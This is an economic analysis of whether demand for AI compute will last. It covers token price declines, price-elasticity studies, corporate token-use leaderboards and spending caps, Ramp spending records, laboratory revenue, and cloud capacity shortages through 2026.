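| Epoch AI: cost of reaching a given benchmark score | about −92% |

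Du's rates are converted from half-lives of 1.55 and 1.10 years. Du found no clear trend for the most expensive models. The tiers are defined by price, which limits how far prices within each tier can fall. The fitted curves explain less than a third of the variation.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Getting 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. This method measures what a buyer could pay for a fixed result, whether or not many buyers choose that option.

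New models account for nearly all of the decline in the hedonic index. Developers seldom change the price of a model once it is on sale, but they release new ones that do more for the money, and customers move to them. The usage-weighted index even rose, because Google and DeepSeek each raised the low introductory price of a model after it became popular.

The gap between 17% and 71% shows that buyers used much of the improvement to get better models rather than to save money. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern on OpenRouter in 2025, when the median capability score of the tokens used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 while average prices held roughly steady. Such upgrading supports spending and is a better sign for data centres than growth in cheap tokens. The 83% fall in the average price during 2026 suggests that much of OpenRouter's later growth came from cheaper tokens.

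The result of any crude elasticity calculation also depends on the choice of price index. OpenRouter's volume grew about 35-fold a year over the period Zhang and colleagues cover. Dividing the logarithm of that growth by the logarithm of the price decline gives an elasticity of about 3 with the hedonic index and 19 with the average price paid, neither of which is believable.

### What the econometric studies measured

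To isolate the effect of price, researchers need prices to differ for reasons unrelated to demand, which is rare in this market because the best models tend to be both expensive and popular. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an early study of OpenRouter, called the response of demand to price an open question. Fradkin followed 249 models from January to April 2025 and examined how use of competing models changed when a new one appeared. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took users from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Google released the cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, use of comparable models did not visibly fall, so the new model seemed to have expanded the market. However, a large application that joined OpenRouter in the same week could also have caused the expansion.

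Fradkin also found that popular applications used several models at once. This makes switching easy, so a model can gain or lose users quickly without any change in total usage. Companies that buy directly from a cloud host appear less likely to switch. Demirer and colleagues found in Microsoft's records that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their usage.

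Demirer and colleagues estimated price elasticities by comparing how many tokens different hosts sold, since several hosts can offer the same open-weight model at different prices. Using 32,539 daily observations, they found an elasticity of 0.55 without accounting for differences between models. The estimate rose to 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model, and to 1.11 when they also accounted for lasting differences between hosts.

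The last estimate has a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5. It also measures something narrower than the demand for AI. If a host cuts its price by 10% and gains 11% in traffic, much of the increase may come from other hosts of the same model, and total use may hardly change. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which can make customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues reason that the elasticity of the whole market must be substantially smaller than their estimate and conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run.

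Zhang and colleagues compared models rather than hosts. After adjusting for capability and other features, they found an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. They had hoped to use DeepSeek's cheap releases of January 2025 as a natural experiment, but competitors' prices barely changed. The same method gave similar estimates for other eight-week periods, which showed that they were measuring ordinary price differences between models rather than the effect of DeepSeek's releases.

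They also obtained two higher estimates of the elasticity. The first, based on how token use responded to changes in a model's own list price, was 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49. The second was about 1.4, the elasticity at which a profit-maximising seller would choose the median gross margin of 73%. A seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price, because its sales would fall by a smaller proportion than its price rose.

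| Study | What the estimate compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts selling the same open model | 1.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models, adjusted for capability | about 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same model before and after a price change | 0.87 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sellers' profit margins | about 1.4 |

All four describe how buyers choose between sellers or models. Lisk (2026), an honours thesis at New York University on the same marketplace, acknowledges this limit and draws conclusions only about substitution within OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens made with OpenRouter, comes closest to an answer for the market as a whole. It describes total demand as inelastic, but notes "some evidence" that people used certain very cheap and fast models for so many more tasks that they consumed more tokens overall.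 More tokens alone would not establish a Jevons effect, which requires greater use of computing.

Cheaper tokens might also lead people to use more of them for each task, for example by letting a model reason longer or call more tools. Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts this, but they could not confirm it with their data. Their estimates of how tokens per request respond to price range from −0.12 to +0.19, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

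Long-run demand could be much more elastic than any of these figures. A company may need a year to notice that a task has become affordable, build a product around it and find customers, and a comparison of daily prices would miss this. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even when switching between models, buyers take about five and a half weeks to complete half of their adjustment to a change. Demirer and colleagues accept that falling prices may explain much of the growth in use from year to year. No seller appears to have tested long-run demand by giving randomly chosen customers lower prices for a year or more and comparing their use with everyone else's.

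The uncertainty about elasticity matters a great deal for data centres. If the price of a given capability keeps falling by 71% a year, the elasticity would have to be about 1.6 for price cuts alone to double spending in a year. With an elasticity of 0.7, price cuts would reduce spending by about 31%, and new uses and better models would have to nearly triple demand at constant prices for spending to double. That could happen, since demand on OpenRouter has grown faster than that.

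### Why individual models lose their customers

Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its initial growth period, and about 96% within a year. Newer models from competitors take roughly four fifths of the lost share, so these losses don't show that demand for AI as a whole disappears within months.

However, the finding concerns individual models, not total demand for chips. Because OpenRouter's total revenue was growing about twelvefold a year, a model still on sale after a year earned about as much as it had at the start. When customers switch models, a host can run the new one on the same accelerators. Total demand for chips falls only if the new model uses less computing per token and customers don't buy enough extra tokens to make up for it.

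Rapid turnover puts pressure on the laboratories that rent the chips. They have to keep training new models just to retain their customers, and each model has only a short time to earn back its cost.

### Prices below cost and flat-rate plans

Token use that depends on prices below cost may disappear when the subsidy ends. Whether sellers are charging too little depends on which costs one counts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compared 2024 prices for two of Meta's open Llama models with the cost of renting the chips to run them. It used a deliberately simple calculation and found that hosts charged more than the rental cost, but less than twice as much. That margin also had to pay for staff and idle capacity. The gross margins that Zhang and colleagues observed likewise suggest that many sellers earn more from a token than they spend on serving it.

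Zhang and colleagues calculated that in 2025, after paying for inference, Anthropic did not earn enough to cover the depreciation of its models, and OpenAI did so only if its spending on free users is excluded. When they spread development costs over the longer lives that official statistics assume for software, both companies showed a surplus. On the less favourable calculation, investors are covering part of the cost of the models behind each token. If that money ran out, the companies would have to raise prices or train less, and less training would reduce the demand for chips.

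Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* notes that the large laboratories charge developers a simple price per token without volume discounts, and sees this as a sign that they were putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Tunguz argues that vendors cut prices when cash is plentiful and raise them when it is tight, and that record capital spending had made cash tight at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI by 2026. Google had raised the price of all its models, although Anthropic had given up its luxury pricing in late 2025. Buyers who stay after a price increase are better evidence of durable demand than buyers who arrive after a discount. As a rough guide, the response to list-price changes, an elasticity of 0.87, implies that a 50% increase would reduce a model's token use by about 30% and raise its revenue by 5%. Many of the lost customers would probably switch to another model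 rather than stop using AI.

Flat-rate subscriptions are a more extreme case, because an extra token costs subscribers nothing until they reach the plan's limit. A customer might pay $100 a month and use 400 million tokens. If the seller switches to a metered price of $1 per million tokens and the customer keeps the same budget, use falls to 100 million tokens. The seller's revenue doesn't change, but serving the customer takes about a quarter as much chip time. Ending a subsidy can therefore improve a laboratory's finances while reducing its need for data centres.

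The econometric studies above all rely on data from metered sales, so they cannot show how subscribers react to paying by the token. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to bill OpenClaw use by the token made it possible to test this. Comparing the same customers' use before and after the change, including any use they moved to a competitor, would show how much demand remained at the higher price.

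## What business customers spend and why

When a company pays for AI, its employees pay nothing for an extra token, just like subscribers on a flat-rate plan. In early 2026 several large employers even rewarded staff for using more tokens, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing. By the summer many companies had set limits instead.

### When employers rewarded token use

A Meta employee built an internal leaderboard of AI token use called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the 250 heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. That is nearly a tenth of what Google's model APIs processed in an average month of early 2026. Meta engineers told *The Pulse* that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little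 or no result, and that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work.

A Microsoft engineer described similar tricks. The engineer asked an AI agent questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features nobody planned to release, and gave it tasks that would have been faster to do by hand. The engineer was fairly new and did this for job security, because Microsoft tracked AI use. Salesforce showed its developers the minimum it expected them to spend, which at one point was $100 a month on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and $70 on Cursor. Some met the target by having the tools write software unrelated to their work. Many looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

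Amazon employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a ranking, according to a Financial Times report described in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at the counts anyway.

Employers paid for these tokens more to change their employees' habits than to get the output of any particular request. That can be a sensible purchase. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's incentives unhealthy but also told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working unless someone gives them a reason. One Meta engineer suspected that the company instead wanted records of AI use to train its next coding model. Either way, the extra demand would shrink once employees had formed the habit or the company had collected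 enough records.

Rankings did not always lead to waste. Shopify built one in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition among users. Its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are building. If someone's spending suddenly jumps, the system cuts them off until they confirm that the increase was intentional.

Estimates of Meta's bill for the 30 days range from about $60 million to $900 million. Gergely calculated the higher figure from Anthropic's published prices, at about $15 per million tokens. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Anthropic's first-quarter revenue at $4.73 billion, or about $1.6 billion a month, so a $900 million bill would have been more than half of a month's revenue. Gergely thought the bill could exceed $100 million even with discounts, but it may have been lower still. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending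 software, found that its customers paid about $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in April, far below the list price, because of caching and volume. At that rate, Meta's tokens would have cost about $60 million, or $700 per employee.

*TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) estimates that Meta accounts for 3% to 5% of Anthropic's revenue, which would have been $47 million to $79 million a month in the first quarter. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have lost at most 5% of its revenue even if all the tokens Meta used had been wasted and Meta had stopped buying them.

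No such limit exists for business use as a whole. Reporters wrote about these companies because their behaviour was striking, so the companies are not a fair sample. None of them separated useful tokens from wasted ones, and even a developer who inflates the count does real work with some of the tokens. Comparing usage at Meta or Amazon in the months before and after the ranking closed would give a usable estimate of the waste, but neither company appears to have published those figures.

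### Caps and closures

Meta took down its token leaderboard within two days of the first press report. Other companies followed with closures, caps or new billing (Quartz and Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*).

| Company | What had happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Staff competed for a place in the ranking | Removed the ranking; a memo told staff that token use alone is no measure of impact |
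| Amazon | Staff ran trivial tasks to climb a ranking | Closed the ranking; an executive told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" |
| Uber | Spent its 2026 AI budget in about four months | Capped each employee at $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request |
| Microsoft | Staff inflated their token counts | Cut back employees' access to Claude Code |
| GitHub | Customers used its coding assistant heavily at a flat rate | Began charging by use on 1 June |

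Uber's problem was different from Meta's. Uber spent a year's budget in four months, three times the planned rate, which can happen without any gaming if the tools turn out to be more useful or more expensive than the finance department expected. Uber's management worried about the return. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) quotes a senior executive who found the spending "harder to justify" because Uber could see no clear link between token use and better features for its customers.

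Big Technology's *The Token Reckoning is Here and It’s Not What You Think* (2026) argues that this kind of waste is the more serious one. A company can end gaming by removing a leaderboard, but if employees use AI for real work and still produce little of value, it has to find better uses or buy less. The article cites an estimate by the start-up EntelligenceAI that only 18 cents of each dollar spent on AI turn into shipped product, with the rest going to bug fixes, rewriting and review. The estimate is harsh, since human programmers also spend much of their time fixing and reviewing code. Quartz reports on a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, which found that coding agents raised the volume of code by 741% but the number of software releases by only 20%. Releases are also a crude measure of value, but such a wide gap suggests that tokens and code are poor measures of what the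 employer gains.

Finance departments began paying attention because the bills were so large. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that token costs at many of the large businesses Bain advises had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, which comes to $48 million a year that no manager had planned for. Sam Altman called corporate concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

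GitHub's change affected customers who had been paying a flat rate. One user posted a screenshot of a bill that rose from about $50 to $3,000, and many others said they had cancelled. People who complain online are more likely than others to have had a large bill, so their posts can't be used to estimate how much usage continued at the new price.

### What 50 companies said about their budgets

Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wanted to know whether companies such as Uber and Meta were typical. In June 2026 they spoke to more than 50 corporate customers, some of them at a conference held by the software company Databricks. Most had set a hard cap, but the amounts varied widely.

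| Company | Monthly limit per employee |
|---|---|
| Aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
| Pharmaceutical company | $500 |
| Workday and Stripe | about $2,000 |
| Cybersecurity company (a guideline) | $800 for junior staff, $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff |

A cap reduces spending only if people reach it, and at many of the companies most employees never came close. But when the aerospace manufacturer introduced its $250 monthly limit, some heavy users reached it in four days.

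Averages are therefore a poor guide to where the money comes from. A travel technology company with 1,500 employees gave most of them a default budget of $200 a month. Those budgets would total at most $3.6 million a year. The company spent just under $10 million, so well over half must have come from people with larger allowances, which could reach tens of thousands of dollars a month.

Companies also saved money without cutting use. The travel company changed its default model from Anthropic's Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, and the aerospace manufacturer switched off Opus 4.8. Employees at companies with Microsoft 365 drafted their ideas in its free, unmetered chatbot before using metered tokens on Claude or OpenAI's Codex. The chatbot still runs on accelerators, so drafting there reduces the customer's bill more than it reduces demand for computing.

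Huang and colleagues concluded that the headlines were overblown and blamed the famous cases on poor incentives and lax oversight. They saw no material risk to AI budgets in the second half of 2026 and expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's API sales to keep growing at their current monthly pace. SemiAnalysis has an interest in the subject because it sells investors and companies a model for forecasting AI revenue, which the article advertises. People who attend an AI conference are also likely to work for companies that are keen to buy AI. The finding that caps had become normal is more convincing than the forecast, because it came directly from the interviews and is less favorable to the AI market.

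### Ramp's spending records

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* uses records of what companies paid, rather than what people say about their budgets in interviews. The sample covers more than 70,000 US businesses that pay through Ramp's corporate card or bill payment service. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts chatbot and coding subscriptions, API tokens and rented GPU computing as AI spending. It ranks companies by AI spending per employee and reports the median for the top 1%, the top 10% and all companies in the sample.

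| 2026 | Top 1% | Top 10% | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,401, later revised to $7,976 | – | about $12 |
| August (first estimate) | $7,205 | – | – |
| October | about $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

These monthly amounts per employee don't necessarily reflect employees' own use. A ten-person start-up that builds its product on Claude pays for its customers' tokens, and Ramp would divide the bill by ten. Ramp's sample also overrepresents technology companies. Huang and colleagues estimate that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee a year on AI, whereas Ramp's median firm was already spending $136 in the spring.

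Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the top 1% of spenders, who supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) notes that late transactions had just raised the July figure by several hundred dollars. The 9.7% drop compares this revised July figure with an unrevised August one. The first estimate for August was less than 3% below the first estimate for July. Ramp also warned that the top 1% is a small, volatile group and that many engineers take August off.

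The fall reversed in later months. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the top 1% spent 9% more per employee in October than in September, and over 40% more than the first estimate for August. Total AI spending in Ramp's data reached a new peak but grew only 1.65% that month.

Spending grew slowly while prices fell rapidly. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September, and by another 21% in the month before Kharazian's November update. If total spending rose by 1.65% while the price fell by 21%, volume must have grown by nearly 30%. This estimate is approximate because the price comes from customers who use Ramp's token-tracking product and the spending total also includes subscriptions.

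Over the summer, sellers cut their prices and buyers moved to cheaper models. OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and the most capable models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% a month later. Businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for their staff. From the start of August to early September, the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 38%, to 48 cents, and the average price of Anthropic's fell by 22%, to 90 cents. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic probably still had some power over its prices but was losing it.

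American businesses did not make these savings by moving to Chinese models. Only 3.6% of the companies on Ramp's platform bought open-source models, which Ramp measures by payments to services such as OpenRouter. That figure overstates the share, because those services also sell closed models. The large volume of cheap Chinese tokens on OpenRouter is therefore weak evidence about the average American company.

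Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, which matches an estimate by Huang and colleagues that coding brings in over 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Engineering spending has fallen from its summer peak, while customer support's share of the total grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian doubts that support can replace engineering as a source of growth, partly because it can often use cheaper and faster models.

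If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about a seventh of the week's tokens, or 14%. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. He infers that employees still start and supervise most AI use. Automated systems that answer business customers would also be used less on Sundays, so the pattern doesn't rule out automation, but it makes it unlikely that agents running unattended all weekend produced much of the year's growth.

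Ramp sells software for controlling AI costs, so it benefits commercially when companies worry about them. A year earlier, Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* argued that the leading indicator of a bubble would be businesses ceasing to spend on AI, and noted that the share of firms paying for it had fallen 0.7 percentage points to 43.8%. By October 2026 the share was 56.8%. Ramp changed its method in between, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but the earlier dip did not mark the start of a decline.

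### Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue

The two laboratories' revenue covers the whole market, including the large companies that Ramp's sample underrepresents. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose its accounts. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year before.

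| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | – | – |
| Second quarter | over $11.5 billion | about 144% | about $6.8 billion |
| Third quarter | $17 billion | about 47% | about $5.5 billion |

A company's percentage growth usually slows as it gets larger, but Anthropic also added fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second, which is harder to explain by size. The second quarter included the last months of the leaderboards, and the third came after the caps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers other explanations: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's competing Astra model was impressive, and some people say that AI use dips in the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Ramp's October figures don't yet show this. Spending on Anthropic's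 tokens rose 0.5% that month, and spending on OpenAI's rose 2.1%.

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter is very weak evidence about demand because, according to Sacra, almost $22 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly unchanged from two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Flat revenue is consistent with the small October increase in Ramp's records, but Ramp does not cover consumers, on whom OpenAI also depends heavily.

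In September, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure included the full value of sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud host $100 to use a laboratory's model and the host keeps $25, the laboratory is left with $75 under either accounting method. It reports $100 of revenue and $25 of costs under gross counting, but only $75 of revenue under net counting.

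Anthropic reports gross revenue, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that this makes it look larger than companies that report net revenue. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, which is more than a third higher than OpenAI's net figure of $50 billion but about the same as OpenAI's gross figure of $70 billion.

Gross revenue better indicates what customers are willing to spend on AI, while net revenue is closer to what a lab can spend on computing.

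### How many businesses use AI, and what they gain

Revenue could keep growing if heavy users spent more or if more companies became heavy users. Surveys offer some evidence on the second possibility, but they disagree about how many companies use AI. According to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do over 60% of computing and publishing firms. The overall share is less than half of Ramp's 56.8%.

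*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. These omissions lower Ramp's estimate, so they cannot explain why it is twice the Census Bureau's. The more likely explanation is that Ramp's customers are more interested in technology than other businesses.

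Many employees use AI at work, but often only occasionally. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. This leaves room for use to grow. It is also consistent with Ramp's evidence that spending is growing slowly outside a small group of technology and finance companies.

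The evidence that AI pays off is weaker than the evidence that companies use it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI, according to Axios. One reason may be that employers don't use the time AI saves. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, which Rogelberg describes, 42% said regular AI use saved them about a day a week, but 66% had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time.

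These surveys count companies, but revenue depends on a few heavy spenders. The median firm on Ramp's platform spends $16 per employee a month, which it recovers if AI saves each person about half an hour a month, an effect too small to show up in its profits. A company that spends $10,000 per employee a month needs a large and visible return, unless its investors are willing to wait for one. The 37% would be more informative if McKinsey published it separately for the heaviest spenders.

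### Renewals after budgets tighten

A company may first buy AI because it expects a benefit, because its competitors have bought it, or because its managers are curious about it. By the time it decides whether to renew, it has seen the results. If it has also set a budget by then, any money it spends on AI is money it can't spend on something else.

Suppose AI is worth its price to 100 companies and not to another 100, and none of them knows in advance which group it is in.

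| | AI is worth its price | AI is not worth its price |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 100 |
| Buy in the first year | 90 | 70 |
| Renew under a tight budget | 80 | 20 |

Of the 160 companies that make a first purchase, 56% get their money's worth, compared with 80% of the 100 that renew. Counting only first purchases would therefore overestimate lasting demand by 60%.

The usual measure of renewal is net revenue retention:

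net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now ÷ what they paid a year ago

A result above 100% means that increased spending by some customers has more than offset cuts and departures by others. Sacra reports about 900% for Anthropic as of 30 September 2026. PitchBook (2026) had estimated between 140% and 170% in June, before Anthropic disclosed the number.

Anthropic's total revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, while last year's customers raised their spending ninefold. If both figures cover the same periods, those customers now supply about three quarters of revenue and account for most of its growth.

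The 900% figure is weaker evidence of renewal than it appears, because it would be the same whether every customer stayed and spent nine times as much, or customers who had supplied 40% of revenue left and the rest spent fifteen times as much. It also compares autumn 2026 with autumn 2025, when companies were only beginning to use coding agents heavily. A harder test will be to compare spring 2027, under the new budgets, with spring 2026, when rewards for token use were at their height. A result above 100% would be much stronger evidence of durable demand.

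Anthropic's revenue also depends on relatively few customers. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year, together supplying 74% of revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of roughly $230 a year each, about the price of a basic subscription. No customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together accounted for about 25%.

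Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasises that these customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has committed to buying computing for years. Because customers are free to leave, their spending is stronger evidence of current demand than spending under long contracts would be, but revenue could also fall quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, which fits the rapid turnover of models on OpenRouter.

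Ramp's October figures are the best available sign of what happened to spending once budgets tightened. The top 1% of firms spent 37% more per employee than in the spring, even though leaderboards had closed and tokens had become much cheaper. This increase is not a retention rate, because Ramp's description suggests that it picks the top 1% afresh each month. A company that halved its spending would then drop out of the group and another would take its place. Ramp could measure retention by reporting what the companies that were in the top 1% in April spend now.

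Many of the heaviest spenders are start-ups funded by venture capital, according to Kharazian, so their renewals depend partly on investors' money.

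## Shortages reported by cloud hosts

Spending records cover only the computing that customers were able to buy, and the largest hosts say they could have sold more. Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, said on an a16z podcast on 23 October 2026 that the company's capacity for 2026 had sold out, that 2027 was "largely sold out" and that "a good chunk" of 2028 had gone too, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026) adds that he thought Amazon could make good use of a lot more money.

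Jassy was describing the large blocks that customers reserve in advance. Amazon holds back some capacity for customers who rent machines on demand and for Bedrock, its service for running models, but that capacity may also be tight. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) describes a discussion among engineers who had trouble getting ordinary on-demand machines and met similar limits at other hosts. Engineers without such trouble had less reason to join in, so this is only anecdotal support.

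### What the hosts have said since 2025

Early in 2026, Jassy said Amazon was "monetizing capacity as fast as we can install it", according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*. On the July earnings call, when he predicted shortages in 2026 and 2027, he also called existing demand for 2028 "striking", according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. By October he described part of the 2028 capacity as sold. This is a firmer claim, because demand can include customers who have only made enquiries.

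Microsoft's shortage has lasted longer than the company expected. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, forecast that supply constraints would ease in the fiscal year ending June 2026. Three months later she dropped the forecast and said "We know we're behind", according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). CIO Dive reports that by then she expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that fiscal year. She said revenue "could be higher" without the shortage but could not say by how much. Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July 2026 earnings call that demand still exceeded capacity. Hood repeated this in October, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

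Google's own research competes with its customers for computing. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that Pichai said in October that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has first claim on capacity, which can limit cloud sales in the short run. Google Cloud's revenue still rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, notes that sales of complete TPU systems contributed to the increase. These sales are consistent with the reported shortage, because a host that lacks space or power can still sell chips to customers who have both. However, they make cloud revenue a poorer guide to how much computing Google rents out.

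In November, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had not renewed a deal for Oracle's AI cloud, which supported conversational searches in Bing, and was winding down its use of the service. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relays reports, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist hosts, including CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, but had not decided which of them to stop using.

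Microsoft, though short of computing, has given some up, perhaps because it needs less from others as its own data centres open or because it finds their prices too high. It is also selective about which orders it accepts. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) quotes Nadella saying that selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" is "not a business" in his view, though he said Microsoft would still take very large orders if the price was right. Some of Microsoft's unmet demand may therefore come from buyers who offered too little.

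### Why hosts announce shortages

Cloud hosts have reasons to publicise a shortage. Doing so makes disappointing growth look like a supply problem, encourages customers to commit early, and helps justify a large construction budget to investors.

US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about important facts, which limits how far they can exaggerate. Forecasts have more protection if the company labels them as forecasts and warns of the risks, as Microsoft did at the start of its July call. Hood's statement that demand exceeds supply describes the present, so making it would be a legal risk if she knew it was false. Jassy's belief that supply would also be short in 2027 was a forecast. Neither executive had to disclose the size of the shortage or the price at which customers wanted more.

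Revenue provides a partial check on these reports. If customers are waiting, a host that finds extra capacity should be able to sell it at once. Hood said in July that Microsoft's engineers had got more work out of existing chips and brought new ones into service sooner, and that the additional capacity was "quickly monetized". Microsoft then forecast growth of about 45% for its Azure cloud business in the following quarter. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Azure grew 48%, to $33.17 billion, even though some outside suppliers were late. These results support the reports of a shortage, although they are of little use for judging demand after 2026.

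### Chips, memory, power and buildings

A data centre needs chips, buildings and power, among other things, and the scarcest of them limits how much computing it can supply. The bottleneck has changed over time. In autumn 2025, Nadella said Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. A year later, Microsoft and other companies reported delays at several stages.

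Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all of its Trainium3 AI chips by mid-2026. CPUs are scarce too. Nadella said in July that they matter as much as GPUs for running agents, which may help explain why engineers struggled to rent ordinary machines from Amazon. Intel, which makes CPUs, said shortages of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Packaging is the step that encloses a finished chip and connects it to the rest of the machine.

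Hosts have mostly described the memory shortage as a cost problem. Amazon's 2026 budget grew because of higher memory prices, and Hood also cited component prices.

Cloud hosts often measure their capacity by the electricity it can draw. Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts in the year to autumn 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). Microsoft added about one gigawatt in the second quarter of 2026.

A cloud host can finish a building and still have to wait for the utility to connect it to the grid. Hosts seldom distinguish this delay from slow construction in their statements, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes to the shortage.

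Delays can also occur after the building is ready. IREN, a specialist host, postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 because of a customer's revised design and suppliers' schedules. Microsoft said that over the past year it had nearly halved the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use in its largest regions.

A chip that sits unused until power is available loses part of its useful life before it earns any revenue. The hypothetical accelerator in the first section had to rent for $1.64 an hour to break even over five years. If it spent the first six months in a warehouse and became obsolete on the same date, the owner would have four and a half years to recover the price, and the break-even rent would rise to about $1.77 an hour. A shortage of powered buildings can therefore reduce the return on new chips while raising rents for those already in service.

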